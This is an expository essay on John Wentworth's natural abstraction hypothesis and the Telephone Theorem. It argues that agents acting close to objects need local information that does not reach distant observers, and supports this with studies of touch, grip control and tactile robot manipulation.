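# Information that reaches distant observers and the concepts that acting agents need

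## The argument that concepts summarise what reaches distant places

An abstraction is a short description of part of the world that leaves out most of the detail but still lets whoever uses it predict something. "Temperature", "tree" and "water bottle" are examples. A mind is far smaller than the universe around it, so it has to rely on abstractions. It is much less obvious whether two minds with different bodies, histories and purposes would settle on the same ones. A natural abstraction is one that many different minds would learn to use. The natural abstraction hypothesis is the conjecture that such abstractions exist and include most everyday human concepts.

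John Wentworth, an independent researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want), argued for the hypothesis in a series of online essays between 2020 and 2022. People care about trees, cars and other people and hardly at all about quantum states, so he wants to know whether a machine will have concepts like "tree" at all. His argument is about physics and information, and it applies to mice as well as machines. Noise destroys most information on its way to distant places. According to Wentworth, a concept is a summary of the little that gets through, and different minds end up with similar concepts because the same information reaches all of them. The obvious problem is that agents also touch things, build them and take them apart, and at close range a detail that never travels far can decide what happens.

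### Keeping what matters far away

Wentworth (2020), in *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, proposes that abstracting means keeping the information relevant to things far away and dropping the rest. To make this precise, he models the world as a large collection of variables, one for each small piece. For each variable X, some of the others count as nearby, whether in space, in time or in a causal diagram. An abstraction of X is a function f(X) that keeps all the information X contains about the variables that are not nearby.

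Wentworth's *Public Static* (2020), an overview of the same ideas, opens with the example of a gas. We can predict its pressure very precisely from the number of particles and their average energy, without information about the individual particles. A comment under *Public Static* gives the example of a pocket calculator. When someone types 3 + 4, the exact voltages in the circuit affect things more than a few microns away only through the answer, 7.

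Mutual information makes "all the information" measurable. The mutual information between two variables, I(X; Y), is the amount, in bits, by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other. It equals H(X) − H(X | Y), where H(X) is the uncertainty about X and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. A witness's report shares one bit with the toss if it is always correct, none if the witness guesses, and about 0.53 bits if it is wrong one time in ten.

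The other term, "sufficient statistic", comes from statistics and means a summary that keeps all the information in the data about a chosen question. For example, if someone tosses a bent coin a hundred times to estimate its chance of landing heads, the number of heads is a sufficient statistic, because the order of the heads and tails adds nothing. In symbols, f(X) is sufficient for Y when P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X)), so someone who knows only the summary can predict Y as well as someone who knows all of X. A sufficient statistic is minimal when it can be computed from every other sufficient statistic, which means it contains no unnecessary information. So, on Wentworth's definition, an abstraction of a thing is a sufficient statistic for predicting whatever is far from it.

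### The Telephone Theorem

*The Telephone Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) treats the whole world as the children's game of Telephone, in which players whisper a message along a row and the last one announces a garbled version.

In a line of twenty unreliable witnesses, each reports what the one before said and is wrong one time in ten. The second witness's report carries 0.32 bits of information about the original toss, the fifth 0.08, the tenth less than 0.01 and the twentieth less than a ten-thousandth of a bit. These mistakes compound, so a 10 per cent error rate at each step eventually removes almost all the information. In the real game, though, the length of the message tends to survive, because players pass on roughly as many words as they hear.

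The physical counterpart is Wentworth's toaster, whose temperature someone tries to read from the air across the room. Successive layers of air molecules pass the "message" along. The air is cooler than the toaster, but no information is lost through the cooling alone, because anyone who knows how much cooler the air is can correct for it. Stray air currents also change the signal, and because they are unpredictable, nobody can correct for them.

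Wentworth formalises the row of players using Markov blankets. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that carries all influence between its inside and its outside, so once you know the state of the blanket, learning more about the inside tells you nothing more about the outside. One example is the walls of a closed box, together with the state of its contents when the box closes and when it reopens. Markov blankets are everywhere in the physical world because nothing travels faster than light and things interact directly only with their neighbours. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, *15 - Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), he pictures them as nested spheres in space and time. The spheres can be any distance apart, so "far away" in the theorem means many blankets out, not a number of metres or seconds. Whoever applies the theorem chooses the blankets, and a different choice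 can give a different summary.

Let M₀ be the state of some thing and M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on the states of successive blankets around it. Each blanket depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it, which makes M₀ → M₁ → M₂ → … a Markov chain. The proof idea is short:

1. Passing a message along cannot add information about where it came from (the data processing inequality). So I(M₀; Mₙ) can only fall or stay level as n grows.
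2. Mutual information cannot go below zero.
3. A quantity that never rises and has a floor must approach some limit, provided it was finite to begin with.
4. Near that limit each further step can cost only a sliver. The far blankets therefore pass on almost perfectly whatever information they still hold.

Information can partly survive a single step, but if a little is lost at every step, it is gone long before it reaches a distant place. After very many steps, information has therefore either survived almost completely or been lost almost entirely.

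Wentworth stated the theorem only informally. *Natural Abstractions* (Lang, Jenner and Chan, 2023) gives a formal statement and a full proof. For any Markov chain M₀ → M₁ → M₂ → … whose variables are discrete or have a probability density, there is a function fₙ for each blanket Mₙ such that fₙ(Mₙ) is a sufficient statistic of Mₙ for predicting M₀. These functions can be chosen so that fₙ(Mₙ) also converges in probability to a fixed random variable as n grows.

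The required function fₙ(Mₙ) is the prediction P(M₀ | Mₙ), the full set of odds that the nth blanket implies for the state of the thing. The proof makes step 4 exact by showing that the information lost between blanket n and blanket n + 1 equals I(M₀; Mₙ | Mₙ₊₁), which is what the inner blanket could still add for someone who had already seen the outer one. Far enough out, this is nearly zero. Someone who sees both blankets can predict M₀ just as well from the inner one alone, because all influence runs through it, and almost as well from the outer one alone, because the inner one adds almost nothing. The predictions from each blanket alone must therefore nearly agree. *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions* (2023), an appendix by the same three authors, reduces the theorem to P(M₀ | Mₙ) = P(M₀ | Mₙ₊₁) in the limit.

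In a comment under *The Telephone Theorem*, Leon Lang called the mathematics pretty tautological, though he found the proof non-trivial. He has a point, since most of the content is that a finite amount of information can't keep shrinking at a steady rate forever.

Wentworth makes a stronger claim, that only "deterministic constraints", quantities that are equal from one blanket to the next, carry information over long distances. Read strictly, this is false, as an example in his own essay shows. Suppose someone cuts two pieces of string to match a first piece, throws the first away, cuts two copies of each copy, and so on. Every cut has a random error with standard deviation σ, so no string exactly matches its parent. The average length of a generation changes much less, because generation n has 2ⁿ strings with independent errors and so adds only σ²/2ⁿ to the variance of the average. These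 additions sum to σ², so after a thousand generations the average is still as good a guide to the original string as one direct copy would be. With a single copy per generation, the variance would grow to nσ², and the original length would eventually be impossible to recover. The constraint in this example is deterministic only in the limit, and the information survives because there are so many copies.

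The theorem does not determine how small the surviving summary is. It also holds for a chain in which every blanket copies the last one perfectly, so that no information is lost. Lang, Jenner and Chan make this point in their appendix against Wentworth himself, who had at times cited the theorem as a reason to expect low-dimensional summaries, meaning summaries that consist of only a few numbers. Any evidence that only a few numbers survive in our world has to come from examples. The theorem also describes only what survives in the limit of large distance, so what survives at any finite distance is a separate question.

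### A box of gas and a gear

The argument works fully for a gas in a sealed box. Time plays the part of distance, and each blanket is a snapshot of all the molecules at a later moment. Collisions between molecules are chaotic, so even the smallest uncertainty about the first snapshot grows until it is impossible to predict where a given molecule is or how it moves. Quantum physics guarantees some initial uncertainty. The only information that survives is about the quantities that the dynamics conserve: the energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box. These are the variables of school thermodynamics, or equivalent to them (temperature, density and pressure). If someone found another conserved quantity, Wentworth would add it to the list.

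Nate Soares sharpens the example in *A rough and incomplete review of some of John Wentworth's research* (2023). He had pursued the same idea before he looked into Wentworth's version. He numbers the particles and considers how well someone could predict the velocity of particle 57 after a very long time. Someone with near-perfect knowledge of the starting state and enough computing power to follow every collision could predict it precisely. Anyone with much less than that, however clever, can do no better than the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution, the standard statistical spread of molecular velocities for a given average energy. A student and a superintelligence both end up with the concept of "energy" because neither has a better one available. Soares calls it a wild hope that "tree" and "window" are like this too.

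A gear is a more everyday example. It consists of an enormous number of atoms, yet someone who wants to predict what the rest of the gearbox will do needs only one number, the gear's angle of rotation. You can also work out how fast the whole gear turns from any small patch of it, by measuring the average velocity of the patch's atoms and their distance from the axis. But you can learn the velocity of one particular atom only from that atom. So different minds may track different things about the gear, such as its speed, mass or temperature, but none will track the thermal motion of an individual atom.

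In 2022 Wentworth used this second feature to redefine natural abstractions as functions of redundant information, information that can be recovered from many separate parts of a system. To test for it, one erases one part, redraws it at random from the distribution the other parts imply, and repeats this many times. The information that remains is redundant. The two definitions are closely related, because anything that passes through many blankets is present in each of them. Lang, Jenner and Chan sketch an argument that information at a distance is always a function of redundant information, but they warn that the sketch is not a proof. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an online survey entry, lists two later mathematical theories: "natural latents" by Wentworth and David Lorell, and "condensation" by Sam Eisenstat.

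### The hypothesis in three parts

In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth (2021) adds a claim about minds and splits it into abstractability, human-compatibility and convergence.

Abstractability means that for most physical systems, the information relevant far away fits into a summary much smaller than the system. The gas and the gear are examples, as is a resistor in a circuit. Given the voltage across the resistor and the current through it, which obey V = IR, knowing how its molecules move doesn't help predict the motions of molecules at the other end of the circuit. Wentworth's broadest evidence is the success of science. Billions of things could in principle affect how fast a sled runs down a hill, from the wetness of the snow to the phase of the moon, but an experimenter who controls perhaps a dozen of them gets the same speed every time. Lang, Jenner and Chan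 strongly agree that our universe has good small summaries at large distances, but deny that anyone has proved it.

Human-compatibility means that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth argues for it from the way small children learn words. A baby can learn the word "apple" after seeing an apple and hearing the word once or twice. But by his rough count, there are 2 to the power of 2 to the power of a million ways to sort all possible one-megabyte images into apples and non-apples. A learner with no prior idea of what a concept looks like would need something like 2 to the power of a million examples. So babies must start with a strong bias about which groupings of things are worth a word, and natural abstractions would explain where that bias comes from. The argument that babies need a strong bias is persuasive. The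 argument that natural abstractions explain it is weaker, because any strong bias shared by babies and their parents would also explain the learning, whether or not it had anything to do with distance.

Convergence means that a wide variety of minds learn and use approximately the same summaries. Not every mind needs every concept. Someone who has never encountered snow has no concept of it, but will learn it from very few examples. But convergence does require natural abstractions to be discrete, with clear gaps between them. Otherwise, a mind could track some weighted mixture of a gear's speed and temperature instead of tracking each separately. The weights could vary continuously, so there would be endlessly many such concepts, and two minds could hold slightly different ones. The hypothesis rules this out by assuming that minds use only a discrete set of abstractions. Lang, Jenner and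 Chan note that the mathematics doesn't support this assumption, since it treats all the surviving information as a single lump.

Wentworth regarded abstractability and human-compatibility as questions to test by experiment. He hoped that convergence could also be studied through theorems about which kinds of mind learn which abstractions in which environments. When Lang, Jenner and Chan reviewed the work in 2023, they found no such theorem and no major experiment. Wentworth had reported two small experiments but had not written them up. An attempt to compute natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a simple simulation on a grid, basically failed, and an attempt on a network that generates images went quite well.

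### Four premises

With the mathematics and the hypothesis side by side, the argument from distance to shared concepts runs as follows.

1. Influence is local. Whatever affects a distant place does so by way of everything in between.
2. Most information about a thing disappears on the way.
3. What minds need to know about a thing is what reaches far from it.
4. So different minds, which all need the same small body of information, come to share concepts.

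Premise 1 is ordinary physics. Premise 2 rests on the gas, the resistor, the sled and many similar cases. By the Telephone Theorem, any information that does survive must pass almost perfectly from one blanket to the next. Premise 4 is the conclusion, and it needs the extra assumption that concepts come in separate pieces. Soares doubts that it would follow even with that assumption. He guesses that once the notion of a natural abstraction is loose enough to include windows, there will be a great many natural abstractions, and which ones a mind attends to will depend on its design, training and goals.

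Premise 3 extends the argument from physics to minds. The best short case for it is the example of a mouse running from a cat, in Lang, Jenner and Chan's account of Wentworth's view. The mouse gains nothing by tracking how each hair on the cat moves, because noise washes out the effects before they reach the mouse in any form it could predict. The cat's position and direction have lasting effects, so the mouse should track them. The same holds for many goals besides survival, so very different creatures should need to predict much the same things.

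Wentworth's second reason, given in the AXRP interview, is that we are mostly interested in agents that steer things far away from themselves. He says we mostly don't care about something that optimises only a one-centimetre cube around itself. An agent that wants to affect distant things can do so only through the information that reaches them, so it will care about that information. He offers this as recent thinking and says the mathematics does not yet deal explicitly with agents. *The Telephone Theorem* also presents it as his belief that most human abstractions summarise information relevant at a distance.

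The theorem involves only the state of a thing and a series of blankets around it. It includes no agents with goals or actions, and, as Lang points out in a comment, the receiver never varies in the mathematics. Premise 3, the premise under examination here, has to supply all of this from outside the theorem.

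## Where the observer stands, and why agents stand closer

Minds are often close to the things they deal with. A locksmith works with the lock in hand and learns much about it that could not be detected from across the street. This counts against premise 3 of the argument from distance, which is that what minds need to know about a thing is the information that reaches far from it.

The definition in *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* tests a summary of X only on variables far from X. Anyone holding X is nearby, as are their fingers, their tools and whatever they do next, so a summary can pass the test perfectly and still omit something that person needs. The objection is to assuming that a summary good enough to predict distant things is also good enough to decide what to do here. It doesn't affect the Telephone Theorem, which doesn't connect those two properties.

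### Two marks on a box

Suppose a locked box is red or blue, and its lock has a notch on the left or the right. The colour and the notch position are independent, and both options are equally likely in each case, so each feature carries one bit. Information about the box then travels outward step by step, as it did along the row of unreliable witnesses. Each step copies the colour without error but flips the reported notch position with probability 0.1.

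After n steps, the copy of the notch agrees with the original with probability (1 + 0.8ⁿ)/2. After one step, the copy is right with probability 0.9 and wrong with probability 0.1, a difference of 0.8. Each further step multiplies that difference by 0.8.

| Steps from the box | Information about the colour | Information about the notch | Correct guesses about the notch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 100% |
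| 1 | 1 bit | 0.53 bits | 90% |
| 5 | 1 bit | 0.08 bits | 66% |
| 20 | 1 bit | 0.0001 bits | 50.6% |

In the limit, an observer knows the colour for certain and can only guess about the notch. The summary guaranteed by the theorem therefore contains only the colour. All distant observers would agree on the colour, whatever they were like, so the argument from distance works to that extent.

Suppose an agent at the box has two keys. The brass key opens a lock with its notch on the left, the steel key opens one with its notch on the right, and the wrong key jams the lock permanently. To choose the right key, the agent needs to know which side the notch is on. The box's colour is the only information about it that reaches distant observers, but colour is independent of the notch's position, so an agent that knew only the colour would do no better than chance.

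Suppose the contents are worth £100. An agent that must choose a key using the evidence available five steps away wins £66 on average, and one choosing from twenty steps away wins just under £51. So it is worth paying up to about £34 to walk over from five steps away, and about £49 from twenty. Most creatures can move, and this is one reason they do. The theorem takes the observer's position as given, which is fine for asking what distant observers have in common, but an agent with a decision to make can go to where the information is.

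The example was designed to make premise 3 fail. Suppose instead that the maker paints 95 per cent of left-notched boxes red and 95 per cent of right-notched boxes blue. Then the colour indicates the correct key 95 per cent of the time, from any distance. Someone standing one step away, whose view of the notch is right 90 per cent of the time, should go by the colour even when the two disagree. Here the far-reaching summary contains nearly everything the agent needs, and premise 3 is close to true. The premise is therefore an empirical claim about how often information about the details that determine the right action reaches distant observers. The original example shows only that the premise can fail completely while the theorem holds.

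### Four sets of information

"What minds need to know" covers at least four different sets of information about a thing.

*Information at a distance* is what blankets very far out still contain about it.

*Information at contact* is all the information about the thing that is present at its surface, in the first blanket. It includes all the information at a distance, because information must cross the first blanket to reach a distant observer.

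*Usable information* is the part of the contact information that a particular body can pick up and act on. If the first blanket is M₁ and the body's senses turn it into a reading S, then I(X; S) can't exceed I(X; M₁) and is usually far smaller. A body with different senses gets a different S from the same surface.

*Decision-relevant information* is whatever would change the agent's best action. If we group together all the states of a thing in which the same action is best, the decision-relevant information is which group the thing's current state is in. This depends on the available actions and what the agent wants, and the definition doesn't refer to where the thing is.

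Three more facts about the box are enough to separate these sets. The box has a radio tag that broadcasts a number, and a faint ultraviolet ink stamp that can't be read from more than a few steps away, even with the right lamp. The box may also be empty, in which case there is no reason to bother with the keys, but nothing on the outside shows whether it is.

| Fact about the box | Reaches far | Available at contact | Usable by a person without instruments | Would change that person's best action |
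|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its colour | yes | yes | yes | no |
| The side of the notch | no | yes | yes | yes |
| The number on the radio tag | yes | yes | no | no |
| The ultraviolet stamp | no | yes | no | no |
| Whether the box is empty | no | no | no | yes |

No two columns match, so no two of the four sets are the same by definition. The only fixed relations are that far-reaching information and usable information both lie within contact information. Premise 3 requires a much stronger relation, that the set in the last column lies mostly inside the set in the first.

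The information that reaches a distant observer is sometimes also what an agent needs in order to act. The cat-and-mouse example is so persuasive because the mouse needs to know the cat's position and direction, which a distant observer can also see, but a mouse already under the cat's paw needs to know other things.

A distant observer can see some, but not all, of what an agent needs to know about a water bottle. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth says that about six numbers summarise the position of a bottle he can pick up and move, even though it contains roughly a mole of particles. Daniel Filan, the interviewer, adds that you also need to know whether the lid is open, and Wentworth allows a few more numbers for that. The lid matters to someone about to put the bottle in a bag. An observer across the room can see that the lid is on, but not whether its thread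 has caught.

### Early versions of the worry

Readers raised parts of this objection almost as soon as Wentworth published. Leon Lang remarked under *The Telephone Theorem* that the receiver, M₀, which is the thing to predict, stays the same while the evidence, Mₙ, moves further and further out. Wentworth's claim about human concepts needs the reverse, where the evidence is a nearby thing and the predictions are about many different places far away. Lang thinks it is unclear whether one can then discard any information about the nearby thing.

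This is only a minor obstacle with a single chain, because mutual information is symmetric, so Mₙ contains as many bits about M₀ as M₀ contains about Mₙ. It is a real obstacle with many receivers. Suppose an object has a hundred independent bits, and a hundred cables each carry a different bit to a different town. The theorem holds along every cable, and each town gets a one-bit summary, but a summary that serves all the towns must keep all hundred bits.

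Lang's comment doesn't bring the observer closer to the thing observed, but two readers of Wentworth's 2021 essay on testing the hypothesis came nearer to doing so. One wanted to extend the theory from objects to actions. For instance, a simplified model of a town might include "the grocery store" as an object and "go to the grocery store" as a single valid move. The reader expected it to be harder to say anything interesting about abstractions of actions, because a good one depends on how the agent interacts with the world as well as on the world itself.

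The other reader started from a neuroscientific account in which the neocortex builds most of our general picture of the world with one consistent statistical procedure, which could explain why people's pictures agree. But in this account, the rest of the brain contains a great variety of structures that evolution has shaped in much finer detail, and the neocortex is directly exposed to them. The reader suggested studying cases in which some of the complexity of a system's goals lies in something the thinking part is in direct contact with, rather than something it observes from a distance. Hunger seems a fair example, since it shapes many of our decisions and the brain doesn't have to observe the stomach from a distance. The reader did allow that these structures may compress well too, so this is only a reason for doubt.

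In the same discussion, Wentworth granted that what a mind cares about affects which abstractions it uses. An alien that cares about nothing on the Earth's surface will probably have no concept of a tree. But he held that the set of available abstractions is the same for everyone, and that values only affect which of them a mind uses.

It isn't clear whether the notch is on the menu under this view. If it isn't, the agent with the two keys needs a concept that the theory doesn't supply. If it is, distance doesn't explain everything on the menu, and something else has to explain the rest. The second option is more attractive, but it means giving up the claim that concepts are summaries of the information that reaches distant observers.

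### Which way is far?

Filan put a related difficulty to Wentworth in the AXRP interview. He gave the example of a house with two directional antennas, one beaming out *The Simpsons* and the other the heart rate of everyone inside. Naively, he said, the theory doesn't seem to handle this well.

Wentworth agreed that different directions can carry different information, and said that many other directions carry none. One can draw the blankets along either beam, and the resulting abstraction may depend on which beam is used. He also described versions of the theory that don't use blankets. In those, one follows everything that propagates in any direction and looks for regions of the world that share a lot of information. The episode of *The Simpsons* then belongs to a cone of air in front of the antenna, just as the rotation speed of a gear belongs to the gear. Wentworth agreed with Filan that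 the speed wouldn't be available to somebody standing outside the gearbox.

This answer is coherent, but it is a large concession, because it makes the information a person can get about the house depend on where that person stands. Two neighbours on different sides could know entirely different things about it, though each has a good summary of what reaches them. The gear is a more awkward case because it is a standard example of a natural abstraction. If its speed is not available outside the gearbox, and a mechanic has to open the box to learn it, then "far" can only mean far across the gear itself, from one tooth to another.

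Wentworth could make a similar argument about the notch. Blankets can also be successive snapshots of one object, as they were for the gas. A notch in steel lasts for decades, so it is information at a distance after all, if distance is measured in time.

This is probably the best defence of premise 3 that stays within the theory, but it no longer gives a small summary, because every scratch on the lock and every grain in the steel also lasts for years. A gas loses almost all information about its earlier state, whereas a cold solid keeps almost all of it. Blankets that run outward through space give a short summary of the box that omits the notch, while blankets that run forward in time give one that includes the notch among a huge number of details that nobody uses. The agent's decision distinguishes the notch from the scratches, because the choice of key depends on the notch.

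### Optimisation at a distance

In May 2022 Wentworth proposed a definition of agency, which he calls optimisation at a distance, that in effect replies to all of this. Adam Shimi had suggested to him a couple of years earlier that the idea might be important.

The usual way to model an agent is to draw a causal graph of the world and cut it in two, with the agent on one side and its environment on the other. Arrows into the agent are observations, and arrows out of it are actions. Wentworth has three complaints about this model. Air molecules constantly bump into a person's hair, and each bump would count as an observation or an action. The location of the cut is also ambiguous, since drivers often think of the car as part of themselves. Finally, the model allows a rock to count as an agent, because one can draw the cut around it and say that its goal is to do exactly what it does.

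Wentworth's solution is to count something as an agent, or at least as an interesting one, only if it steers things far away from itself. As in the Telephone Theorem, "far away" means that many layers of the causal graph lie in between. When someone plans a party weeks ahead, the layers are the states of the world between now and then. By the theorem, the planner can affect the party only through information that survives all those layers. He then redefines actions as the surviving information that goes out from the agent, and observations as the surviving information that comes in. Collisions between hair and air no longer count, except through a few totals such as temperature and pressure. The exact position of the cut no longer matters, because well-conserved information is nearly the same from one layer to the next. The rock no longer counts as an agent, since it steers nothing outside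 itself.

Wentworth uses this to answer the objection, arguing that interesting agents, like the planner, will care about what propagates. When a reader asked about an agent that cares only about things right beside it, Wentworth replied that he probably doesn't care about that agent, because it will stay in its tiny corner of the universe and mostly not affect him.

Another reader brought up bacteria, which follow chemicals that are immediately present. Wentworth replied that a bacterium is steering its own future state, which is far in time from its present decision. That is reasonable, but it makes "far" very broad. Someone buttering toast would also be optimising at a distance, because the finished slice lies many layers of molecular events in the future. Nearly every action would qualify, including those of the agent that stays in its corner, if it cares what happens there tomorrow.

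### From far goals to near ones and back

Wentworth had at first resisted Shimi's suggestion because of a technical point. Let X be the distant state that the agent cares about, u(X) the value it places on that state, and A its action. Define a second utility function directly on actions:

u′(A) = E[u(X) | do(A)]

The right-hand side is the average value of the distant outcome if the agent makes A happen. The "do" marks an intervention rather than an observation. For example, someone who sees a barometer needle rise can expect better weather, but pushing the needle up doesn't change the weather.

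Dynamic programming gives the same quantity by working backwards from X. It assigns each possible state of the layer just before X the average value of u that follows from it, then uses those values to do the same for the layer before that, and so on back to A. Each action then has a score, and an agent that picks the action with the highest score behaves exactly like one that aims at X. So anything that optimises far away also optimises something nearby. The worry was that this would make the distinction between near and far meaningless.

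Wentworth answers that the converse doesn't hold. If two actions lead to the same distribution over X, they score the same under every possible u, so a system that prefers one of them to the other can't be optimising X under any u. The rock's supposed preference for staying where it is is an example, if its exact position doesn't affect anything far away. Practically any system trivially counts as optimising something nearby, but he argues that optimising something far away need not be trivial.

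He says that he hasn't shown that it is non-trivial, and the box suggests that the distinction is less sharp than it looks. Take an agent that can move the notch and only wants it on the left. We can redescribe this agent as caring about the twentieth copy. Moving the notch from right to left raises the chance that the twentieth copy reads "left" by 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2 percentage points. A utility function that values a "left" reading there about 87 times as strongly as the agent values having the notch on the left will reproduce its preference exactly. At a hundred steps the factor is about five billion. Some factor works at every finite distance in this example, so a near goal and a far one differ only in how implausible the factor is. In the limit, where the information is completely gone, no factor works.

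### What the agent has to know

Premise 3 doesn't follow even if we accept Wentworth's definition and consider only agents with distant goals. His reply establishes which outcomes matter to these agents, but not what they need to know, at the place where they act, to bring those outcomes about.

Suppose the locked box contains medicine for a distant town, and the agent cares about nothing except whether the medicine gets there. This is optimisation at a distance by any standard. Let u be 1 if the medicine arrives and 0 if it doesn't, and suppose that it arrives whenever the lock opens. With the notch equally likely to be on either side, u′(brass key) = u′(steel key) = ½. The formula can't tell the two actions apart, because it averages over everything the agent hasn't looked at. To separate them, add the notch N as something the agent knows:

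u′(A, N) = E[u(X) | do(A), N]

The brass key now scores 1 and the steel key 0 when the notch is on the left, and the scores are reversed when it is on the right. The goal is as distant as before, and whether the agent achieves it still depends on equally local knowledge.

An agent's choices can carry a small local fact a long way, but an agent that reads the notch correctly keeps the notch from making a difference in the town. It delivers the medicine whichever side the notch is on, so nobody in the town can tell the side from the delivery. If the agent ignored the notch and always used the brass key, the medicine would arrive only when the notch was on the left, and the town would learn the side, which is the full bit. People who looked only at what reaches distant places would therefore miss the fact that the agent most needed.

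Wentworth's own picture of optimisation at a distance has the same feature. He compares it to a phased array, a large set of small antennas controlled together so that their waves combine into one strong beam. The beam is simple and travels far, but it forms only if each antenna sends its wave at the right moment. Two equal antennas half a wavelength out of step cancel each other. Whoever runs the array needs all the timing settings, which a distant receiver could never recover from the beam. When a reader objected that the picture leaves out the long loops in which an agent and its environment repeatedly act on each other, Wentworth agreed that a two-way version was obviously the right one for modelling agents. Each pass through such a loop can bring in more local information.

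The redefinition of observations makes matters worse, because if an observation is by definition part of the summary that survives many layers, an agent that feels the notch with its finger has not observed it. One reader wondered whether Wentworth was assuming that the agent already has the right concepts, and suggested that observations might cover only part of the summary. That doesn't help with the notch, because the definition is already too narrow to include it. The obvious fix is to keep Wentworth's definition for actions, where the distant effect is what matters, and return to the ordinary meaning of observation, which includes feeling something with a finger.

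A bacterium's search for food shows how the two kinds of information fit together. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth describes how *E. coli* finds a sugar cube dropped into its water. The sugar gets thinner with distance from the cube, but any single measurement by something so small is extremely noisy, so the cell has to track the concentration over time. Molecules on its surface gain phosphate groups when they meet sugar and lose them at a regular rate. If the concentration stays constant, even at a high level, the number of phosphates drifts back to a baseline, so a high count means that the concentration is rising. The cell keeps swimming as long as the concentration rises. When it falls, the cell stops, tumbles and heads off in a random direction.

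Information about the cube's presence has travelled through the tray, and every cell ends up near the cube because of it. This much fits Wentworth's account well. But each cell acts on whether the sugar at its own surface is rising at that moment. When it is rising for one cell, it is falling for a neighbour swimming the opposite way, so neither can use the other's information.

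## What touch and handling reveal

Cases like the invented box with two keys also arise when people handle real objects. Measurements of touch, grip and robot arms show how fine the detail is and how much handling depends on it.

### What a fingertip can pick up

Skedung, Arvidsson and colleagues (2013), in *Feeling Small*, made 16 surfaces that had the same chemistry but regular wrinkles of different sizes. The ridges were between 300 nanometres (billionths of a metre) and 90 micrometres (millionths) apart, and between 7 nanometres and 4.5 micrometres high. Volunteers drew an index finger across pairs of surfaces, including two smooth blanks, and rated how alike they felt. The finest pattern they could tell from a blank had ridges 760 nanometres apart and 13 nanometres high, according to *Potential for touch screens found at your fingertips*, a news release from KTH, the Swedish university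 that took part. Peachey (2014), in *"Feeling Small" While Paring Leather*, a blog post on thinning leather with a knife, compares that height with the thickness of a sheet of copy paper, which is nearly 8,000 times as great.

People can also feel chemical differences between surfaces that are even smoother. Derkaloustian, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026), in *Frictional instabilities as an alternative to friction coefficient in fine touch perception*, coated silicon wafers with six different films, each nanometres thick. The wafers looked identical, and their roughness was below one nanometre. In each trial, a participant touched three wafers, two with the same coating, and picked the odd one out. Across 600 trials, the ten participants chose correctly more often than chance (one in three) for all six pairs of coatings.

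To find out what the participants might be feeling, the team slid a soft rubber finger over each coating at four speeds and under four loads. The finger slid steadily, juddered in slow waves, or stuck and then jumped free. The more two coatings differed in how often the finger slid steadily, the more easily people told them apart. Average friction, the usual measure, gave a correlation in the wrong direction. The journal labels the evidence "incomplete". Because the study used only six pairs of coatings and a rubber finger in place of a real one, this explanation is less secure than the finding that people can tell the coatings apart.

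If the explanation is right, it complicates the use of I(X; M₁) for information at contact, which assumes that the information is already present at the surface. The juddering depends on the softness, pressure and speed of the finger as well as on the coating, and there is none until a finger slides, so an agent gets this signal only by acting. The objection is limited, though, because light reflected from a thin film depends on its thickness, and a suitable optical instrument could probably distinguish some of these wafers without touching them. A person across the room can't do so partly because of the limits of the human eye, and not only because of noise along the way.

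Fingertips also differ from person to person. Skedung, El Rawadi and colleagues (*Mechanisms of tactile sensory deterioration amongst the elderly*, 2018) asked 30 women aged 19 to 25 and 30 aged 67 to 85 to compare wrinkles 20 and 100 micrometres apart. The younger women called them different 97 per cent of the time and the older women 63 per cent. However, 13 of the older women did as well as the younger women. The other 17 improved significantly after the researchers put a glycerol moisturiser on their fingers.

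### How a hand keeps hold of things

When a finger and thumb hold an object up against a downward load L, each supports half the load, so each must press with a force of at least L/(2μ), where μ is the friction coefficient between skin and object. For a 400-gram object, that is about 2 newtons if μ is 1 and 4.9 newtons if μ is 0.4. With less force, the object slips and falls. Much more force tires the hand and can crush something fragile.

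Johansson and Westling (1984), in *Roles of glabrous skin receptors and sensorimotor memory in automatic control*, had nine people lift an object with its sides covered in silk, suede or sandpaper. The light was bright enough to find the object but too dim to see which material covered it. People gripped harder when the material was more slippery, using only slightly more force than they needed to hold the object. They also adjusted their grip after washing their hands, which changes the friction but not the object. The right force therefore depends on the relation between the object and the skin at that moment, not on the object alone.

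When the material changed between lifts, people first gripped with the force that had suited the previous material. Their fingers started to adjust within about a tenth of a second of gripping. If the object slipped slightly, the correction began 60 to 80 milliseconds later, and people rarely noticed the slip. When Johansson and Westling numbed the finger and thumb of three participants, the adjustment to friction disappeared. With silk, the numb fingers sometimes slid up over the object while it stayed on the table, and no automatic correction followed.

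*High-resolution imaging of skin deformation*, a later study of 16 people, reports that skin within the area of contact compresses slightly before the object starts to slide, and argues that these compressions provide essential feedback for a stable grip. Not everyone seems to need such fine control. In *Grip force control under sudden change of friction*, friction clearly affected the grip of only 12 of 20 people during a lift. Eleven of those 12 adjusted before the object left its support, after a median of 363 milliseconds, which is much slower than in 1984. The other eight people gripped harder at lift-off. People can thus manage without knowing the friction by gripping harder than necessary, as long as the object is sturdy and the effort doesn't matter.

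### The same robot with and without touch

Numbing a hand removes more than one kind of sensation, and three people are a small sample. Robots allow a cleaner comparison, because researchers can train the same policy (the network that turns sensor readings into movements) on the same demonstrations with and without touch. Yang, Tangri and colleagues (2026) did this in *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras*, using one robot arm and 1,000 real attempts. Every version of the policy had one camera on the scene and another with a first-person view. Some also had a wrist camera, and some had pressure-sensitive pads inside the gripper.

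| Task | Wrist camera | Successes without touch | Successes with touch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place a block in a tight space | yes | 15 of 30 (50%) | 19 of 30 (63%) |
| Place a rigid block | yes | 15 of 25 (60%) | 15 of 25 (60%) |
| Place a sponge without squashing it | yes | 19 of 25 (76%) | 22 of 25 (88%) |
| Put a straw through a lid | yes | 26 of 60 (43%) | 39 of 60 (65%) |
| Take a marker out of an opaque bag | no | 13 of 60 (22%) | 49 of 60 (82%) |
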